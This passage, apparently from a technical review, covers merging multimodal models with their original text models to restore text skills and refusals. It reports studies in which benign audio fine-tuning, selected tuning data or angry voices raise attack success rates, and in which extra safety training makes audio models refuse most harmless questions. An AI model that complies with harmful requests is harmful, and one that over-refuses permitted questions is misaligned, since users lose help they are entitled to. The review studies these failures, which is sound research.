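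Dash and colleagues report that merging raised text win rates by up to 50.2 percent and image win rates by up to 20.5 percent over the unmerged model. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. They also compared several image models with the text models they were built from, using open-ended written requests. Aya Vision's win rate fell by 5.9 percent, Pangea's by 16.4 percent and Molmo's by 44.1 percent. The developers of Pangea and Molmo had used replay, with text making up roughly 10 percent of the training data. Replay may therefore preserve factual accuracy better than it preserves the quality of free-form writing, although these models differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

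Differences in scoring probably explain part of why image performance improved at w = 0.4, while the LLaVA model built on Mistral had lost most of its GQA score by w = 0.5. Dash and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge open-ended image tasks, and a judge may reward the fluent, complete answers that a text model is good at writing. GQA requires a short answer in a set form. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that academic tests can penalize an answer for its form, and some mark 0.5 as wrong when the expected answer is 1/2.

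It is not yet clear whether the same w suits smaller models. When Cohere Labs described its version with 3.35 billion weights, it had not yet tested merging on it but planned to try values of w from 0.3 to 0.7. Other researchers have adapted the approach. *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization* (2025) combines Aya Vision's merge with about 315,000 text-only training examples. *PlaM* (2026) restores the text model's function mainly in the later layers, which it describes as underused for images.

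### Model Tailor keeps a tenth of the changes

All of these merges lose some image skill in exchange for better text. Researchers have tried to avoid that trade-off by keeping the changes that matter most for the new skill and undoing the others. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Model Tailor*. They started with models that could already process images and tried to teach them one more image task without losing the earlier ones. Their results therefore concern old image skills, not text ability.

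Model Tailor scores each weight by how much it changed and by how much the error on the new task would rise if the weight returned to its old value. It keeps the 10 percent of weights with the highest combined scores and resets the rest. It then adjusts the weights it kept to make up for the changes it removed.

Tuning LLaVA-1.5 for photo captions raised its caption score from 3.5 to 77.1 but lowered its average on eight earlier image tests from 65.5 to 54.7. Model Tailor, limited to a tenth of the changes from tuning, kept a caption score of 75.4 and brought the earlier average back to 60.2, recovering about half of the loss. DARE, under the same limit, preserved the earlier skills better but scored only 25.6 on captions. Zhu and colleagues did not compare their method with plain interpolation, so it is uncertain how much choosing weights so carefully helps.

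Later methods refine the selection. In *AdaDARE-γ*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2025) adaptively choose which changes to add and control their strength. *Multi-Modality Expansion and Retention for LLMs through Parameter Merging and Decoupling* uses masks to separate the weights for each kind of input, so they don't all have to share one compromise set of weights.

### Locate-then-Merge selects whole neurons

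Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Locate-then-Merge*, apply selection to text ability and compare it with plain interpolation. They noticed that image training changes a small number of neurons far more than the rest. A neuron here is one unit within a layer, together with its row or column of weights. They suppose that the most changed neurons hold the new visual skill, while many small changes elsewhere together damage the model's language ability. Their method, Neuron-Fusion, has three steps.

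1. Locate. Add up the absolute changes to each neuron's weights, and mark the neurons with the highest totals.
2. Suppress. Reduce the changes throughout the network, for example by keeping only the largest 20 percent and resetting the other weights to their original values.
3. Restore. Give the marked neurons back their influence. One version reinstates all of their changes. The other enlarges the changes that survived step 2 until they match the neuron's original total.

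Suppose training changed a neuron's four weights by 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, a total of 0.10, and only the first change survives step 2. The first version of step 3 restores all four changes, while the second doubles the surviving change to 0.10.

Yu and Ananiadou tested LLaVA-style models built on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They do not say whether the Llama was instruction-tuned, but it scored 75.6 percent on GSM8K, almost exactly what the instruction-tuned version scored in Jindal and colleagues' experiment. Each cell in the table gives the average score on seven written tests, followed by the average on six image tests. The Neuron-Fusion row shows the version that had the best overall score on both models.

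| Model | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original text model, with trained encoder and adapter | 62.9 / 48.6 | 56.9 / 32.5 |
| Image model | 57.1 / 64.8 | 55.4 / 63.1 |
| Plain interpolation | 61.4 / 63.9 | 56.9 / 63.2 |
| TIES | 62.4 / 62.2 | 57.6 / 62.6 |
| DARE | 56.9 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 63.1 |
| Neuron-Fusion | 61.9 / 63.9 | 57.8 / 62.7 |

Plain interpolation recovered about three quarters of Llama's lost text ability and nearly all of Mistral's, and lowered average image skill by less than 1 point. Neuron-Fusion improved the overall average by only about a quarter of a point on each model. Yu and Ananiadou say it consistently outperforms existing methods, but they tried five versions, and on each model three scored below plain interpolation.

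Scores on some individual benchmarks also changed more than the averages did. Image training had cut Llama's GSM8K score from 75.6 to 55.2 percent, and plain interpolation raised it only to 66.2. Interpolation also lowered the GQA score from 66.0 to 59.8. As expected, DARE recovered almost no text ability.

Neuron-Fusion's small advantage casts doubt on the idea that the most changed neurons hold the visual skill. *Training-Free Mitigation* assumes the opposite, that the largest changes are the ones that damage language, and moves the most changed weights back toward the text model. Both approaches worked on Mistral-based LLaVA models. How far a method moves the weights toward the text model may matter more than which weights it moves.

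The first row of the table shows the results at w = 0. The original Llama had not been trained on images, yet it scored 48.6 percent on the image tests when connected to the trained encoder and adapter. The original Mistral scored 32.5 percent overall and zero on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Many of its wrong answers were statements that it could not see the image or the choices, or answers that were not among the options. Some of these questions needed no image, such as which closing is correct for a letter. ScienceQA accuracy was 7 percent after the suppress step and 52.6 percent after the restore step.

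### Comparing the set-ups with speech training

| Study | Starting model | Training on images | What the researchers merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat 7B or Vicuna 7B | One pass through LLaVA's instructions, then safety or chat training | Two image models |
| *Training-Free Mitigation* | Mistral 7B or Vicuna 7B | Published LLaVA models | Image model and text model |
| Dash and colleagues | Instruction-tuned Cohere models | About 10 million examples | Image model and text model |
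| Zhu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 or InstructBLIP, which already see | One further image task | The same image model before and after that task |
| Yu and Ananiadou | Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B | LLaVA-style tuning of the whole text model | Image model and text model |

All of these models receive images and answer in text, so they are closer to SALMONN and NatureLM-audio than to models that answer in speech. Most of them also lost much less text ability than the Llama speech model. On Yu and Ananiadou's written tests, the image-trained Llama lost less than 6 points on average. The merges that worked so well therefore had little damage to repair. None of the three studies that merged an image model with its text model measured refusals, so they don't show whether such a merge would have repaired the safety loss that Lee and colleagues found.

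Robot-control models are closer to speech models that talk, because they also have to produce a new kind of output. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) merges two such models, π0.5 and π0-FAST, with the image-and-text model they came from. Both had become good at handling objects but could no longer describe a scene in coherent sentences. Plain averaging, DARE and SLERP recovered little of this ability. Their captions scored only 8 to 10 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference text. Existing merging methods also mostly destroyed the models' ability to handle objects. The paper concludes that a single coefficient for the whole network can't restore language. Its own method recovered coherent captions while keeping strong robot control. Recovery was weaker for π0-FAST, probably because it produces words and actions through the same output layer.

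## Whether merging restores refusals in speech models

Merging restored many lost refusals in text models, but no published experiment appears to have isolated its effect on refusals in a speech model. Two merged voice systems from Alibaba decline most harmful spoken requests. However, Alibaba's researchers don't report whether speech training had weakened these systems' refusals, or whether the merged models refuse more often than the same models without the merge, so it is unclear whether merging restored any refusals.

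### What audio training does to refusals

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?*, giving the same 200 harmful written requests from HarmBench to a text model, Qwen-7B-Chat, and to the audio model made from it, Qwen2-Audio. The attack success rate was 8.2 percent for the text model and zero for the audio model, although the audio model did worse on IFEval and mathematics. This result contradicts their statement that every model they tested except one image model became less safe.

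A harmful-answer rate of zero does not prove that the audio model refused every question, and the rate also depends on which questions are asked. When Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2-Audio on other harmful written questions in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, it gave harmful answers 10.9 percent of the time.

There is better evidence that audio training can weaken refusals in models that already understand speech. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) tuned three such models on harmless spoken questions about subjects such as history and science. They froze the speech encoders and trained the language models with LoRA. Before and after tuning, they played each model the 520 AdvBench requests in a synthetic voice, and a classifier judged the written replies.

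The table shows attack success rates in percent. The third column gives the results for random samples of a quarter, a half and three quarters of the questions. The last column gives the highest rate Roh and colleagues found when they chose the questions that most resembled harmful requests in wording or sound.

| Model | Before tuning | After tuning on random questions | After tuning on selected questions |
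|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 5.4 / 2.9 / 32.7 | 87.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 5.2 / 12.3 / 11.0 | 37.7 |

Even tuning on random questions weakened refusals in eight of the nine runs, though the size of the effect varied erratically. The Kimi-Audio model with the most extreme result answered 87.1 percent of the AdvBench requests but 26.3 percent of a second set, of which it had answered 14.2 percent before tuning.

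In the three tuned models that Roh and colleagues checked, accuracy on spoken reasoning problems fell by at most 5.3 points, so the models had not simply broken down. A written instruction to refuse harmful requests cut their attack success rates on AdvBench from 24–66 percent to below 1 percent. The tuned models could evidently still recognise and decline such requests, but no longer did so by default.

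These experiments start from a finished audio model, so they do not measure what happens when a text model first learns to process speech. But they show that training on harmless audio can remove refusals, as image training did in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

### The same requests in writing and in speech

Another way to look for damage is to compare a finished model's replies to written and spoken versions of the same request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for ten models, using the AdvBench requests, in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*. They counted replies that contained no standard refusal phrase, and separately used GPT-4o to judge which replies were harmful. Each cell gives the percentage for written requests, then for the same requests in a neutral synthetic voice.

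| Model | No refusal phrase | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.0 / 6.9 | 2.3 / 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.9 / 0.4 | 1.0 / 0.2 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.7 / 2.9 | 2.9 / 0.4 |
| SALMONN 7B | 19.8 / 82.7 | 23.7 / 34.2 |
| SALMONN 13B | 30.4 / 79.6 | 48.5 / 72.9 |
| Typhoon-audio | 56.4 / 84.2 | 45.2 / 64.0 |
| SpeechGPT | 8.9 / 34.6 | 19.0 / 17.5 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.2 / 5.2 | 1.2 / 3.3 |
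| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.9 / 3.7 | 2.1 / 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.9 / 8.5 | 1.4 / 3.1 |

Nine of the ten models refused spoken requests less often than written ones, but only five gave harmful replies more often. SpeechGPT refused far fewer spoken requests, yet its harmful replies were slightly rarer. Almost half of SALMONN 7B's replies to spoken requests were neither refusals nor harmful. Some may have been transcripts, since SALMONN tends to treat unfamiliar requests as speech recognition tasks. At least 18 percent of SALMONN 13B's replies to written requests contained a refusal phrase but still gave harmful help.

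In more recent models, the gap between text and speech refusals has largely closed for plainly harmful requests. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and variants in English and Chinese. Without jailbreaks, refusal rates were above 91 percent for GPT-4o-Audio and all the open models, including Kimi-Audio and Qwen3-Omni, and speech lowered them only slightly. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5 percent of the English requests given as text and 92.1 percent of those given in clear speech.

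Comparing how often a model refuses written and spoken requests cannot show how much of its ability to refuse was lost in speech training. If training weakened both kinds of refusal equally, there would be no gap between them. A large gap does not prove forgetting either, because the original text model never learned to refuse spoken requests.

### How often merged voice models refuse

According to the *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report*, the smaller version of Fun-Audio-Chat refused 98.65 percent of the 520 spoken AdvBench requests in VoiceBench, and the larger version refused 99.23 percent. The smaller version failed to refuse seven requests and the larger version four. Among the smaller model's competitors, Kimi-Audio refused 100 percent, Step-Audio2-Mini 93.08 percent and GLM-4-Voice 88.08 percent.

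In *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime*, Alibaba's researchers tested the model of the same name more thoroughly. They used Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that a model should decline, and a Chinese counterpart with 2,726. They also ran 200 multi-turn conversations in each language, with the user trying to get a harmful answer. All requests were spoken, and all answers were written. The first two result columns show the percentage of safe replies, and the last two show attack success rates.

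| System | Do-Not-Answer | Chinese Do-Not-Answer | Chinese conversations | English conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 88.6 | 81.6 | 42.0 | 30.0 |
| SeedDuplex | 78.0 | 69.5 | 91.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime | 91.8 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime | 95.0 | 90.6 | 26.0 | 23.5 |

The new system resists persistent attacks much better than its predecessor, but about a quarter of them still succeed. Five testers also held 50 conversations with each of two models, adapting their attacks to the model's replies. An automatic judge rated 46 of the conversations with Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime (92 percent) and 48 of those with GPT-Realtime-2 (96 percent) as safe.

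### Why the merge cannot take the credit

Neither technical report gives refusal rates for the same model trained without the merge. Fun-Audio-Chat's refusal rate was measured at the end of training, so either the low-rate tuning or the preference training that followed the merge could have changed it. The Fun-Audio-Chat report also gives no refusal rate for the original text model.

AdvBench leaves little room for improvement. A perfect repair could have raised the smaller Fun-Audio-Chat's refusal rate by only 1.35 points, and Kimi-Audio, which had no Core-Cocktail training, refused every request. Differences this small may also come from how the test is run. Roh and colleagues used the same list of requests with a different synthetic voice and judge and found Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to 4.6 percent of them before any tuning.

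DrVoice comes closest to a before-and-after test, but it already refused about 99 percent of these requests before the reset to its original weights, so the reset could barely raise that rate.

Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime had more room to improve, but its developers made several other changes that could explain its results. During distillation, a text model guided its answers. In reinforcement learning, some tasks required the model to decline a forbidden request and explain why, and the reward for answers based on web searches included a safety score.

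The nearest direct evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who merged image and video models but no audio model. All their models came from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which had an attack success rate of 15.9 percent on written HarmBench requests. Averaging two image models and a video model gave a rate of 23.7 percent. Including the original text model in the average lowered the rate to 20.4 percent, and a weighted average of all four models lowered it to 15.4 percent. The original weights therefore seem to help the merged model refuse written requests, but they lowered the rate by only about 3 points in the plain average. Part of the further drop in the weighted average must come from one of the image models, which was already safer than the text model.

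A direct test in speech would need no new training. Researchers could merge a speech-tuned model with its original text model at several values of w, then give each version the same harmful and harmless requests in writing and in speech. They would also have to check that each version still recognized the spoken requests correctly, because a model that misrecognizes a harmful request may give a harmless answer without refusing.

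Another option is to merge with an earlier speech model instead of a text model. Roh and colleagues' models refused most spoken requests before tuning, which changed only their LoRA updates. Lowering the LoRA factor would move the models back toward that safer state without changing the encoder or adapter. Roh and colleagues did not try this, but it would closely resemble the method Farn and colleagues used successfully to repair text models.

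### Why written refusals may not carry over to speech

Restoring the language model layers' original weights should restore their response to written requests, but may not do the same for spoken requests, which reach the layers in a form the original text model never received. With the same weights, SALMONN 7B used a refusal phrase in about 80 percent of its replies to written requests but only 17 percent of its replies to the same requests in speech.

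Roh and colleagues also found that the effect of tuning on refusals depends on whether the training data is audio or text. When they tuned Audio Flamingo 3 on recordings of harmless questions, its attack success rate on spoken requests rose from 7.7 to 20.2 percent. When they used transcripts of the same questions instead, the rate fell to 2.1 percent. Qwen2.5-Omni showed the reverse pattern, with 9.4 percent after training on recordings and 16.4 percent after training on transcripts. Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model's adapter converts sound, but two models are too few to confirm that. Either way, developers cannot assume that a change in weights that improves refusals of written requests will also improve refusals of spoken ones.

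Some safeguards also weaken in speech even when the model refuses plainly harmful requests. Wang and colleagues asked models to repeat, format or save secrets such as account numbers and passwords for software. Gemini 3 Pro revealed the secret in 23.9 percent of written cases and 77.7 percent of clearly spoken ones. The open models revealed most secrets in written cases and slightly fewer in spoken ones.

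In other cases, only the sound of the speaker's voice shows that a request is dangerous. Wang and colleagues tested speech models with requests that are harmless from an adult, such as how to use a power drill, spoken in a child's voice. Although they had reminded the models that the speaker's identity might matter, GPT-4o-Audio gave every child a direct answer. Gemini 3 Pro took the child's age into account in 39.5 percent of its answers. When text models read the same requests with a note that the speaker was a child, the best of them responded appropriately 92.5 percent of the time. An original text model may therefore be able to answer a child appropriately, but merging with it cannot enable a speech model to recognise a child's voice.

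The speaker's emotion can also affect whether a model refuses. MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave harmful replies to 3.3 percent of AdvBench requests spoken in a neutral voice and 16.9 percent of those spoken in a very angry one. A merged model therefore needs testing with varied voices, since tests with a single calm synthetic voice could miss such failures.

### Measuring unnecessary refusals

Yang and colleagues gave three Qwen audio models extra safety training and showed how easily this can make a model refuse too much. One method taught the models to refuse even after starting a harmful answer. It cut Qwen-Audio's attack success rate on spoken questions from 56.7 to 0.3 percent, but raised its refusal rate on harmless questions from 1.1 to 85.5 percent.

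The choice of harmless training examples greatly affected how often Qwen-Audio refused harmless questions. Yang and colleagues paired harmful questions, such as how to teach a dog to kill cats, with similar harmless ones, such as how to teach a dog to befriend cats. The model then refused 7.8 percent of harmless questions, compared with 18.1 percent when the harmless examples were unrelated to the harmful ones. Their own method instead adjusts the model's internal representations, moving harmful questions toward refusal and harmless ones away from it. With this method, the model refused 2.5 percent of harmless questions, and 7.5 percent of attacks succeeded.

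Merging might also make a speech model refuse harmless requests if the original text model was too cautious, as Llama 2 Chat was, or if the merge included a copy with extra safety training, as Djuhera and colleagues do with text models. Alibaba's researchers do not report how often Fun-Audio-Chat or Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime refuses such requests. Both answer ordinary questions well, but they might still refuse harmless questions about medicine doses or household chemicals.

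## How much speech skill merging costs, and why the cases differ

A fair comparison measures each gain in text accuracy against the original loss, because recovering five points is a better result for a model that lost six than for one that lost fifty. It also measures each drop in speech skill against the skill before the merge. Only the Llama speech experiment has enough reported scores for both comparisons. In that experiment, merging alone recovered less than a tenth of the lost accuracy on written questions, and merging after replay cut the model's accuracy in speech by about half. The merge probably recovered so little because the original text model's share was small, and it probably damaged speech so badly because speech tokens are very sensitive to disturbance.

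### Two ratios

For a test of text ability, *recovery* is the share of the lost score that the merge brings back:

recovery = (merged − tuned) / (original − tuned)

For a test of speech ability, *speech loss* is the share of the tuned model's score that the merge removes:

speech loss = (tuned − merged) / tuned

At 100 percent recovery, the merged model matches the original text model. Negative recovery means merging made text ability worse, and negative speech loss means speech ability improved.

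Hsiao and colleagues found that the original model scored 70.0 percent on the written version of LLaMA-Questions. The score fell to 14.3 percent after speech training and rose to 19.3 percent after a linear merge, which recovered 5.0 of the 55.7 lost points, or 9 percent.

The table gives both ratios, in percent, for their main settings. Each cell lists the values for LLaMA-Questions, Spoken WebQuestions and Audio Trivia QA, in that order. In the rows with replay, "tuned" means the model trained with replay, before any merge.

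| Setting | Text recovery | Loss in written answers to speech | Loss in spoken answers to speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear merge | 9 / 3 / 2 | −23 / 27 / −26 | 4 / 25 / 42 |
| Replay, then linear merge | 46 / 19 / 19 | 11 / 21 / 35 | 42 / 60 / 53 |
| Replay, then TIES | 11 / 2 / 9 | 17 / 27 / 37 | 41 / 70 / 57 |
| Replay, then DARE | 81 / −33 / −19 | 20 / 24 / 43 | 45 / 67 / 66 |
| Replay, then LoRA factor 15 | 65 / −13 / 18 | −5 / −3 / −1 | 0 / 12 / −1 |
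| Replay, then LoRA factor 14 | 65 / 2 / 1 | −1 / −5 / −8 | 0 / 24 / 0 |

Some of these percentages rest on very few answers. The 46 percent recovery after replay is five of the eleven questions the model had lost, which could easily be chance. The speech losses in the first row also mean little, because that model could hardly answer spoken questions before the merge. The losses in spoken answers after replay are much more reliable. On LLaMA-Questions, the linear merge cut correct spoken answers from 86 to 50, and all three merging methods caused large losses on all three sets.

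Instruction following recovered less than knowledge did. On IFEval, the linear merge alone recovered about −1 percent of the loss, meaning the score fell slightly further. After replay, the merged model recovered 14 percent of the loss at the prompt level and 18 percent at the instruction level.

### Figures missing from the other cases

The survey *Model Merging* (2026) describes merging to recover lost general skills as common but perhaps less systematically studied than other uses. The published figures support this description.

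Lowering SALMONN's LoRA factor to an eighth recovered 84 percent of its lost instruction following, but the report of that test does not give the figures needed to calculate how much speech skill the model lost.

Recovery has no clear meaning for NatureLM-audio because the original Llama model cannot identify animals by sound, so it has no useful score on questions about recordings. Marincione and colleagues show the merged model's accuracy on the single-name prompts it was trained on only in graphs, but their other numbers give a rough upper limit on the loss. At w = 0.7, the model gave both names correctly for 63 percent of the birds. If it could also have given either name alone for those birds, its accuracy on the single-name prompts was at least 63 percent. The unmerged model scored at most 80 percent on those prompts, so the model lost at most about a fifth of its skill in the merge.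 For marine mammals, the same reasoning limits the loss to 44 percent.

SpeechCombine has no tuned model from before the merge that could follow instructions. The closest substitute is the speech-trained base model with worked examples in its prompt, which scored 71.68 percent on OpenBookQA. The text model scored 83.29 percent and SpeechCombine scored 86.59 percent, so recovery calculated with this substitute would be 128 percent. Such a high figure is more likely due to the text model's less favourable test conditions than to a real gain in knowledge.

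The loss of speech skill is easier to estimate for SpeechCombine, because Du and colleagues also tested the merged model with the full speech vector (w = 1). Compared with that version, the model at w = 0.85 scored 1 to 5 percent better on detecting emphasis, speaking with emotion and speaking with emphasis. At w = 0.80, it scored 8 to 12 percent worse on the same tasks. Speaking with emphasis, for example, scored 30.23 at w = 1, 31.68 at 0.85 and 27.17 at 0.80.

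Tan and colleagues' VoiceBench averages for DrVoice would give a recovery of 38 percent, but those averages mix written and spoken questions and include the effect of further training. Tan and colleagues report no score from immediately after the reset and no spoken-answer score from before it. The *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report* gives only final scores, so neither ratio can be calculated. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* also gives only final scores, and it does not give w.

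### The cases side by side

ORBIT, the shopping model, is in the table because it also had to produce tokens that its original text model lacked.

| Model | Original text model | Tuning before the merge | w | Training after the merge | Generates speech? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama speech model | Llama, about 8B, instruction-tuned | 960 hours of recordings used twice over, then spoken questions; LoRA plus some layers in full | 0.90 to 0.98, depending on the stage | None | Yes, as speech tokens |
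| SALMONN | Vicuna, instruction-tuned | LoRA only | 0.5 or 0.125 | None | No |
| DrVoice | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | About 56,000 hours of speech across both tuning stages; all weights | 0, as stated | Low learning rate | Yes, through a separate head |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | Qwen3-VL-8B or Qwen3-30B-A3B | Part of a programme using millions of hours; all weights | 0.5 | Low learning rate, then preference training | Yes, through a separate head |
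| Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime | A Qwen text model | Audio pre-training in several steps | Not reported | Instruction tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning | No, a separate component speaks |
| SpeechCombine | Qwen3-8B base | 30,000 hours; LoRA | 0.85, plus the instruction vector | None | Prosody tokens only |
| NatureLM-audio | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | About two million steps; LoRA | About 0.7 | None | No |
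| ORBIT | Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | Repeated short stretches | 0.5 at each merge | Yes, after every merge | No, but it produces product tokens |

The Llama speech model is the only one that produces ordinary speech tokens directly from merged layers with no training afterwards, and it has by far the smallest share of the original text model. No other case changes just one of these conditions, so the table does not show their separate effects. The size of each effect is a better test.

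### Too small a share of the original

The quadratic approximation used earlier predicts how much text ability a given share should bring back. The extra error on text shrinks in proportion to w², so recovery should be roughly

1 − w²

For the linear merge of the Llama speech model, which kept 95 percent of the most damaging changes, the formula predicts a recovery of 10 percent. Hsiao and colleagues measured 9, 3 and 2 percent on the three question sets. For SALMONN at w = 0.125, the formula predicts 98 percent, and the measured recovery was 84 percent. Test accuracy does not follow error exactly, so close agreement would be partly luck. Still, the linear merge removed only 5 percent of the most damaging changes, which is enough to explain why the Llama model recovered so little.

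The scores and the small share are measured, but the link between them is an inference that only merges with larger shares could confirm.

The small share cannot explain the damage to speech. Under the same approximation, the extra speech error should grow with (1 − w)². Even at w = 0.90, that is only 1 percent of the gap between the speech-tuned model and the original text model, which cannot speak. But after replay, the merge removed 42 to 60 percent of the correct spoken answers.

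### Fragile speech tokens

The Llama model writes its answer before speaking it, so comparing its written and spoken scores shows where the damage occurred. On LLaMA-Questions, it gave 57 correct spoken answers for every 100 correct written ones after replay, but only 37 after the linear merge. The figure fell from 38 to 19 on Spoken WebQuestions and from 44 to 32 on Audio Trivia QA. So the merge damaged the model's ability to pronounce answers as well as to find them. Pronunciation accounts for about three quarters of the loss on the first two sets.

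A simple calculation shows how a small disturbance could do this. Suppose a spoken answer needs 100 speech tokens and a single wrong token makes it unintelligible. If the model gets each token right 99.5 percent of the time, 61 percent of its answers will be intelligible. At 99 percent, only 37 percent will be. Real speech can stay intelligible with some wrong tokens, and errors tend to cluster, but a small rise in the error rate still affects a long speech sequence much more than a written answer of a few tokens.

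The loss of pronunciation is measured. Its location in the network is only inferred, from the much smaller losses that LoRA scaling caused.

SpeechCombine produces prosody tokens well at w = 0.85 without further training, which seems to contradict this explanation. But a wrong prosody token changes only the pitch, timing or loudness of a word the model has already written out, while a wrong speech token in the Llama model can change the sound of the word itself. SpeechCombine also uses format forcing to keep its output in order. Robot-control models fit the explanation better, because they must produce exact movements and most existing merging methods largely destroyed their ability to handle objects.

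### Distance from the original model

Du and colleagues' argument for a small w and the earlier bounds on interpolation both suggest that merging works less well the further training moves a model's weights from the original. If they move far enough, every mix of the two sets of weights might lose too much speech skill or restore too little text ability.

This is plausible, but no published comparison measures it across the speech models. The amount of training is a poor substitute for that measurement. NatureLM-audio was trained for about two million steps, and merging still restored much of its instruction following. LoRA may have kept the model close to Llama, but it does not guarantee that. Yano and colleagues tried a very large LoRA update, and it lost as much text ability as full tuning.

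The closest evidence comes from Verma and colleagues, who merged their shopping model whenever its weights had moved a set distance. Compared with ordinary training, their method preserved 67 percent of the text ability that would otherwise have been lost, but lost 32 percent of the recommendation accuracy. These figures resemble the two ratios, but they compare separate training runs with different learning rates. Merging on a fixed schedule worked about as well for their larger model, so tracking the distance may not explain the benefit.

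Researchers could measure distance without training by dividing the length of each model's task vector by the length of its original weights. For the Alibaba systems, they would need both the final weights and those from just before the merge.

### Repair by later training

Alibaba's systems suggest that training after a merge can repair the damage to speech. On LLaMA-Questions, Fun-Audio-Chat gives 94 correct spoken answers for every 100 correct written ones, DrVoice gives 85, and the merged Llama model gives 37. On Web Questions, the figures are 67 for Fun-Audio-Chat, 55 for DrVoice and 19 for the merged Llama model. The Alibaba systems' spoken and written scores come from different test collections, so these figures are approximate.

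Both Alibaba systems also generate speech through a separate head and had much more speech training, so they might have spoken almost as well immediately after the merge. The final scores are measured, but any repair by later training is therefore an inference. Testing one training run immediately before the merge, immediately after it and at the end would show whether later training repaired anything, and would take a few extra evaluations.

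The shopping model kept both skills only when merging alternated with training, which offers some support from outside speech. But the lower learning rate in those runs may account for part of the difference.

### Should every layer have the same w?

Most of these merges move all the shared layers back by the same fraction. The quadratic approximation shows when that is the best choice. Write aᵢ for how sharply text error rises when layer i moves away from the original model, and bᵢ for how sharply speech error rises when it moves away from the speech-tuned one. If text and speech matter equally and the layers do not interact, the total extra error for a layer is proportional to

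aᵢ·wᵢ² + bᵢ·(1 − wᵢ)²

and it is smallest at

wᵢ = bᵢ / (aᵢ + bᵢ)

A single w is therefore ideal only if the ratio of text sensitivity to speech sensitivity is the same in every layer. Suppose one layer has a = 3 and b = 1, another has a = 1 and b = 3, and both changed by the same amount. Using w = 0.5 for both gives a total of 2.0. Using 0.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second gives 1.5, a quarter less.

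On the text side of this balance, Wang and colleagues estimated each weight's importance by multiplying its value by the slope of the error with respect to that weight. To check the estimate, they set 3 percent of the weights in an 8-billion-weight model to zero and measured perplexity on written input, where a lower figure means better predictions. Perplexity rose from 3.12 to 3.19 when they zeroed the least important weights, to 5.47 when they zeroed random ones, and to about 260,000 when they zeroed the most important ones.

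Importance also varied across layers, in a pattern that depended on the model. It peaked in the later-middle layers of a 1-billion-weight model and in the earlier-middle layers of the 8-billion-weight one. After full speech training, the smaller model's peak moved much earlier, while importance fell throughout the larger model. Layer-specific values of w that suit one model may therefore not suit another.

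Wang and colleagues then trained the layers at different rates, from 60 percent of the normal rate for the most important layer to the full rate for the least important. On the 8-billion-weight model, this avoided 63 percent of the loss on written Web Questions and 28 percent of the loss on written LLaMA-Questions. Accuracy on the spoken versions of both sets rose by about 2 percent. The equivalent merge would set w between 0.6 and 1 according to each layer's importance. However, they tested no merges, and the improvement could come from gentler training alone. Their speech training also taught the language model only to process speech, not to produce it.

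Yano and colleagues found a larger difference between layers when they added trainable layers to a frozen text model with 1.7 billion weights. The model's word error rates were 2.9 percent on clear recordings and 6.3 percent on harder ones, whether the new layers went into the lower or upper half of the network. But its average score on written tests fell by 10.5 points with the layers in the lower half and only 2.7 points with them in the upper half.

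These results make a single w a reasonable starting point but probably not the best setting. Choosing w by layer could still help only a little, since in image models choosing individual neurons improved only slightly on plain interpolation. Layers also depend on one another, so moving neighbouring layers back by different fractions could create new mismatches. In models that speak, w is especially hard to choose for the last few layers. Wang and colleagues found that these layers lost importance for text during speech training, which is a reason to restore them, but they are also the closest to the speech output. Nobody has yet tested a separate w for each layer in a model that speaks.

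### Adding layers instead of merging

Yano and colleagues' method, multimodal depth up-scaling, never changes the original weights, so there is no w to choose. They inserted copies of a quarter of the model's layers and set the copies' output matrices to zero, so the new layers initially passed their input through unchanged.

Removing the new layers restores the original text model exactly, but also removes the ability to understand speech. A developer could switch the layers off for written requests, but the model would need them for every spoken one, so a voice assistant has only the text ability that remains while they are active. In the best version of the larger model, the method avoided 79 percent of the text loss from full tuning. Its word error rates were 2.3 and 5.3 percent, compared with 2.3 and 5.6 percent for full tuning. In a demonstration, the model also translated a spoken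 sentence into French when given written instructions and a few examples, while the fully tuned model only repeated the word "in".

The extra layers made the larger model about a third bigger. LoRA can also restore the text model exactly if the update contains every change to that model, because switching the update off is the same as setting w to 0. Depth up-scaling's more distinctive advantage is that it preserves most of the text ability while the model processes speech, though Yano and colleagues have shown this only for speech recognition in small models.
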